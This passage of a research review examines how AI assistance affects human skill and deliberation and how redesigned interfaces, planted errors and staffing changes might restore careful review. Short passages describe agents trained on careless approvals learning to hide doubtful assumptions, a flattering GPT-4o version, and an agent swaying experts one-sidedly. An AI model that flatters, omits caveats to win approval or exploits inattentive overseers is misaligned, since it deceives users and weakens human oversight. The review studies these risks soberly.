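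In the first experiment, people who had lost access to the AI solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had never had it. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and someone who was bad at fractions could meet that requirement by copying the AI. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people working alone and only six of the 191 with AI, which probably left a stronger group working alone.

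The second experiment avoided this problem by testing everyone before the AI appeared. Among 585 people, those who had lost the AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for the others, a gap of six percentage points instead of 17. Those who had lost the AI also skipped more problems, 10% compared with 7%, but that difference could be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that they had become less willing to try.

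The loss seemed concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the last problems and skipped 13%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%. These groups had done about equally well on the earlier test, but participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between the groups may explain the results.

People who copied answers also got less practice with fractions, so their lower scores may reflect missed practice as much as a lost habit. Some may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the assistant. The cause is also unclear in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). People who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked, but those who asked may already have been worse at puzzles.

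### Surveys and brain activity

Surveys cover more ordinary work but are weaker evidence of cause. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people about 936 tasks they had done with AI at work. Those more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those more confident in themselves reported more. The survey did not follow people over time, so it cannot show that their thinking had declined. A person may also reasonably think less about a task that AI does well.

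In *AI Tools in Society* (2025), Michael Gerlich surveyed 666 people and found that those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking. Liu and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. Using AI may weaken critical thinking, or people who dislike thinking hard may use AI more.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a widely reported study of essay writers, provides little evidence about whether people who use AI lose the ability or the inclination to think for themselves. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without either. As Mitchell and colleagues note, people using the AI had lower brain connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is related. This is unsurprising, since they were doing less of the writing. To find out whether the writers themselves had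 changed, the researchers had to take ChatGPT away. They did so in a fourth session, but only 18 people took part, and some of them were switching from writing unaided to using ChatGPT.

### Evidence over months and years

Little of this research follows people for long. The coding trial took little more than an hour, and each of the fraction experiments took about 15 minutes. The Polish study covered six months. The accounting firm study covered about nine years, but much of its account relies on memory.

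*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025 and looks in their practice records for signs that AI was replacing practice. Users with stronger signs generally improved more slowly, but this pattern did not hold among those who had reached the teams for major international contests. The contests ban AI, so teams may mainly select people who use it without giving up practice. The study could not assign people to use AI, so something else may explain the slower improvement. For example, a programmer who was losing interest might both practise less and rely on AI more.

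People have used calculators and satellite navigation for much longer. In 2003 Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies of calculators in schools and found that they did not hinder pupils' mathematical skills, even when pupils took tests without them. However, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) tested 50 drivers and found that those who had used satellite navigation more had worse spatial memory. When they retested 13 of the drivers three years later, spatial memory had declined more in those who had used satellite navigation more since the first test. Retesting the same people is a strength of the study, but 13 people are too few to settle the matter.

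Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in colonoscopy to calculators and autopilot, which professionals have learned to trust. Losing a skill does little harm if the tool that replaces it is nearly always right and nearly always available. A calculator is also easy to supervise, because the user decides what to calculate and can often catch a misplaced decimal point with a rough estimate. Satellite navigation chooses the route for the driver, but the driver can usually see that a road is closed. A claims officer who receives a finished refusal letter may see no such sign that it misreads the policy, and can find the error only if they know how to read the policy themselves.

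## Design and staffing changes meant to restore deliberation

An insurer that wants its claims officers to go back to weighing their decisions can change what the screen shows, how it schedules the work, or who does the reviewing. Each change also tests an explanation of why the officers deliberate less. If they miss slow leaks because they read the software's recommendation first, they should catch more when they assess the claim before reading the recommendation.

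### Thinking before the answer appears

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where a hospital may make doctors complete a checklist, pause before a diagnosis or rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three versions on people using AI. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions, but in a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

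One forcing design made people answer before they saw the suggestion, after which they could change their minds. Another made them wait 30 seconds for it. A third showed it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others had no AI. The share who picked the right ingredient to remove was:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
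|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 48% of the time with forcing and 64% without. Forcing therefore recovered 16 of the 41 points lost to wrong suggestions. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether people benefited from answering first or just from having more time before the suggestion appeared.

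Forcing made almost no difference across all the meals, which implies that it slightly lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% to 67%. If q is the share of meals the AI gets right, forcing improves the overall result only when

19 × (1 − q) > 5 × q

or when q is below about 79%. The five-point loss is an inference from rounded averages and could be due to chance. But if it is real, the same design would do more harm than good with an AI that was right 95% of the time, unless the rare mistakes were much more costly.

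Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Participants who liked or trusted their version more tended to do worse on the meals the AI got wrong. On average, though, people were only slightly less inclined to say they would like to use the forcing designs frequently (3.62 out of 5, versus 3.78 for the others), and the difference could be due to chance. They did find the forcing designs significantly more complex.

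### Later tests of cognitive forcing

The order in which people see information seems to matter. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of user reviews influenced people's opinions most when the summaries came first. People who had already read the reviews often did not change their opinion.

But forming an opinion first does not always protect it. Doctors in the heart-sound trial by Schlicker and colleagues gave up correct answers they had already recorded. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric assessments of violence risk. Answering first prevents anchoring on the AI's answer, but a person who believes the AI is the better judge can still defer to it afterwards.

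People can also stick to a first answer too firmly. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) describes physicians who made a diagnosis and then saw an AI's suggestion. Each physician kept more than half of their wrong diagnoses, correcting between 35% and 47% of them. The AI's suggestions also led physicians to abandon some correct diagnoses, though the corrections outweighed this harm for every senior physician.

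Having time to think first also matters. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people wrote essays from a set of documents, with a language model available from the start, only later, or never. With enough time, those who worked alone before using the model best preserved the quality of their essays. Under time pressure, those who had the model from the start did best. So an insurer that makes officers answer first but gives them 48 seconds per claim should not expect much improvement.

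Some designs show people the AI's work but make them answer questions about it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-generated plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

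People who looked for assumptions missed fewer errors than those who considered a changed step, but not significantly fewer than the control group. The assumptions group had the highest accuracy in the raw figures, but the lowest after Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that such questions help. Participants rated doing both exercises as the most helpful, although it was not significantly more effective than doing neither.

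Another approach is to show only part of the AI's explanation, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this on 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting short texts. In these tasks, partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more because they made the answer easier to check.

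### Showing several options

A single recommendation may discourage people from comparing alternatives, so a designer could list several options instead. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested this with clinicians planning treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the AI listed plans to consider, clinicians chose one of those plans 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% of the time for clinicians without AI.

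The list made clinicians more likely to choose the plans on it, whether those plans were good or bad. The share choosing a listed plan rose from 29.7% to 57.2% when the advice was good and from 1.8% to 17.8% when it was poor. Clinicians may have compared the listed plans carefully, but the AI had found the options for them. A list of plans to avoid had less effect overall, but when it wrongly included a good plan, the share choosing that plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

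This suggests that listing options spreads a recommendation's influence over the list rather than removing it. The analysts in Anthropic's farming trial might have benefited from an agent that gave the best case for each method without choosing one, a design the sepsis experiment did not test.

### Planting errors to test reviewers

Airport X-ray machines can insert an image of a gun or knife into the picture of a real bag, then show the screener whether they caught it. The technique, called threat image projection, shows supervisors how many of these images a screener misses. It also gives screeners more targets to find and immediate feedback, which ordinary bags seldom provide.

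Mitchell and colleagues likewise propose planting errors, which they call canaries, in AI output. When a reviewer misses one, they suggest that the employer respond with a break, a change of task or retraining. They did not measure whether this would improve review. The closest evidence is Wolfe's finding that bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find rare ones but also increased false alarms. In Anthropic's test of its paid reviewers, they refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. This shows that planted errors can reveal poor review, but the test does not show that they can improve it.

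Suppose the insurer adds five planted claims a day to an officer's usual 600. If the officer catches 70 of the 100 planted over 20 working days, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is about 60% to 79%, much narrower than the 35% to 93% for catching seven out of ten.

The planted claims also give the officer more reason to check. If the software gets 0.2% of claims wrong, the officer normally encounters about one error a day. Adding five planted errors raises the rate to about 1%, above the 0.8% at which a $20 check was worthwhile in the earlier example. This works only if the officer faces consequences as serious for missing a planted error as for missing a real one. Officers could learn to recognise the planted claims, perhaps because they all use the same fake plumber, and still miss the real errors. The insurer must also remove every planted claim before anyone pays it.

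### Rotation, training and separate reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty measures, including planted errors, drawn from earlier research and their own ideas. Some are for developers, such as grouping related changes so that a user can review them together. Others are for employers, who control hours, duties and pay. Most of the staffing measures are proposals whose effects on the review of AI agents have not been measured.

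Rotation moves people between different tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. An officer might handle claims without AI recommendations every Friday, which would give them a break from approving and keep them in practice. The Polish and Japanese colonoscopy studies give mixed evidence on whether alternating preserves skill, and neither compared it with using AI all the time.

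Breaks and shorter shifts should help if an officer reviews claims badly in the afternoon because of fatigue, but not if the officer reviews them badly from the start of the day because the queue allows only 48 seconds per claim. Comparing error rates at different times of day would help an employer tell which problem it has.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person reviewing an output should not benefit from its approval. A claims officer who earns a bonus for every file closed the same day loses that bonus whenever a check leads to a request for another invoice. A reviewer with no such bonus would be freer to ask for the invoice. But a separate reviewer may lack useful knowledge. The Allegheny County workers who overrode wrong scores knew what the callers had said, while a separate reviewer might have seen only the score. Separating the roles also would not help if the new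 reviewer had to meet a quota.

Gaube and colleagues propose dividing the work further. In their example of an AI that looks for bleeding in brain scans, radiologists would review individual scans, a senior radiologist would audit their decisions, and safety officers would watch for gradual changes in the system.

The evidence for training is better, at least among students. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compared students who had attended a workshop on using AI with students who had not, during a science task. Trained students were 15.5 percentage points less likely to accept a suggested prompt, and the difference was mainly in prompts that were too vague. After accepting a vague prompt, trained students asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Training may work best when people lack a skill, so it may help less with a bored or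 overworked officer, who may already know which questions to ask.

### Three months of reviewing an AI tutor

Few studies have changed a real reviewing job and watched what happened. Faas and colleagues did so with the eight university tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students. Students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, far too many for the tutors to review as they happened. In the ninth week, the researchers made six changes:

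- a filter that let tutors choose conversations by features such as length
- a button to save a conversation for later
- an inbox with comments on the tutors' feedback
- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors
- a way to send messages to students
- a revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' feedback, which told it to explain less and give less revealing hints.

The filter let tutors pick more interesting conversations, though they still found the work repetitive. The sharing page created a sense of community and replaced the private channels tutors had been using to share anonymised conversations. Tutors also used some features in unexpected ways. One used the messages to students to report the assistant's errors, and another saved conversations to discuss with colleagues.

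In questionnaires, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes, and the eighth reported no change. But the better screen did not remove their doubts about whether their reviews mattered.

The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do, and one realised they had criticised it for opposite things in two conversations. Faas and colleagues argue that someone in charge has to decide what counts as a good answer, because an interface can only display a standard that someone has already set. An insurer faces the same problem if it asks officers to catch "unfair" refusals without defining "unfair".

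The study had no comparison group, and the tutors used the new screen for only about three weeks. It measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's errors they caught. More interesting work may encourage people to deliberate, but the study did not test this.

### Training on careless approvals

Careless review could also make the AI worse. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents partly by whether users approve of their work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this could create a feedback loop. A tired user might approve a plan because it is short and confident. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training could make later plans shorter and more confident, and so even easier to approve without reading.

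For example, suppose users approve an agent's flawed plan 70% of the time when the agent states a doubtful assumption, and 90% of the time when it leaves the assumption out. Training on approvals would favour the second version, although the plan is no better. OpenAI's trouble with the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 suggests that user ratings can have such effects, but Mitchell and colleagues present the loop for agents as a risk, not something they have observed. They recommend checking approvals against independent measures of how well people review. A developer could, for instance, plant errors and ignore approvals from users who miss them.

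Some people might object that users will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users must authorise an agent's actions, rather than evaluate pages as they do with a search engine, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is plausible, but experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than new ones, which may be a sign of some adaptation.

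Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but they point out that explanations can mislead people and that a better display can't fix an exhausting schedule.

The objection that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary is harder to dismiss for routine approvals. The paper argues that such reliability has not been demonstrated, and that training on people's preferences cannot provide it if those people review carelessly. Yet an automatic system blocked 89% of the planted commands, while human testers approved most of them. For that task, the evidence is stronger for the automated checks in the inventory than for the measures meant to keep people attentive. A developer could use such checks for ordinary commands and ask people only about plans and other decisions that depend on what those people want.

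### Time, surveillance and worse decisions

An officer with 600 claims a day would have time to give their own first answer on only a fraction of them. The insurer could hire more officers, or require a first answer only for large claims and a random sample of the rest. Shaw and Nave's bonuses and feedback made people reject more wrong answers without adding a step, but feedback also takes work, because somebody has to find out which claims were wrong.

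Checking whether people deliberate can turn into surveillance. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each case while approving just as many, and whether they stop asking for information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that an employer could use the same data to rate or discipline staff. Staff can also learn to satisfy the measure without deliberating, for example by leaving a file open without reading it if they know the software records how long it stays open.

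More deliberation can also lead to worse decisions. In the heart-sound trial, doctors did worse than the AI alone while it was still 90% accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight. People working with an AI could be required to do better than the AI alone, or just no worse than they would without it. By the first standard, an insurer with excellent software might reasonably remove some of its officers from routine decisions. Schlicker and colleagues add that making doctors answer first may help preserve their skills even when it does not improve the decision, but their experiment did not test this.

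### What assistants can do

Developers can also try to make an assistant encourage independent judgement. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it wants the model to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and foster independent thinking over reliance on Claude. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but a student might. Anthropic also notes that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

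In the 2025 versions of its comparable document, the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to help users make their own best decisions and not to flatter them. It also forbids them to steer users in pursuit of an agenda, including by emphasising some facts and leaving out others. Both companies therefore rule out manipulation and one-sided persuasion. Anthropic goes further on ordinary dependence, where an assistant may give accurate, balanced answers and still do all of a person's thinking. The Model Spec deals with unhealthy reliance mainly when people become isolated from others.

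There is little evidence of how far the models fulfil the intentions stated in these documents. Anthropic's farming trial showed that an agent could sway experts while rarely presenting the other side, but the researchers had instructed it to advocate. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand, but it measured harm, and an assistant can avoid harming people without encouraging them to think. A direct test would give people the same model with and without instructions to encourage deliberation, then compare how often they consider alternatives or catch its mistakes.

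Instructions for a specific task can make an assistant delay its analysis. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) includes a prompt for this. After an inexperienced clinician describes a case, the assistant must ask whether they want to share their own assessment and wait for a reply before starting its analysis. This is a mild form of cognitive forcing, since the clinician can decline. However, a clinician who shares a wrong assessment may steer the assistant towards it.

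The best evidence that an assistant can preserve people's thinking comes from the Turkish mathematics experiment, in which a version of GPT-4 that gave hints avoided most of the harm to later exam scores. Its designers knew that the users were there to learn, but a general assistant often has to infer whether a person wants a hint or an answer. If the inference is wrong, a claims officer with forty files left who only wants to know what section 4.2 covers may get a question about their reasoning.
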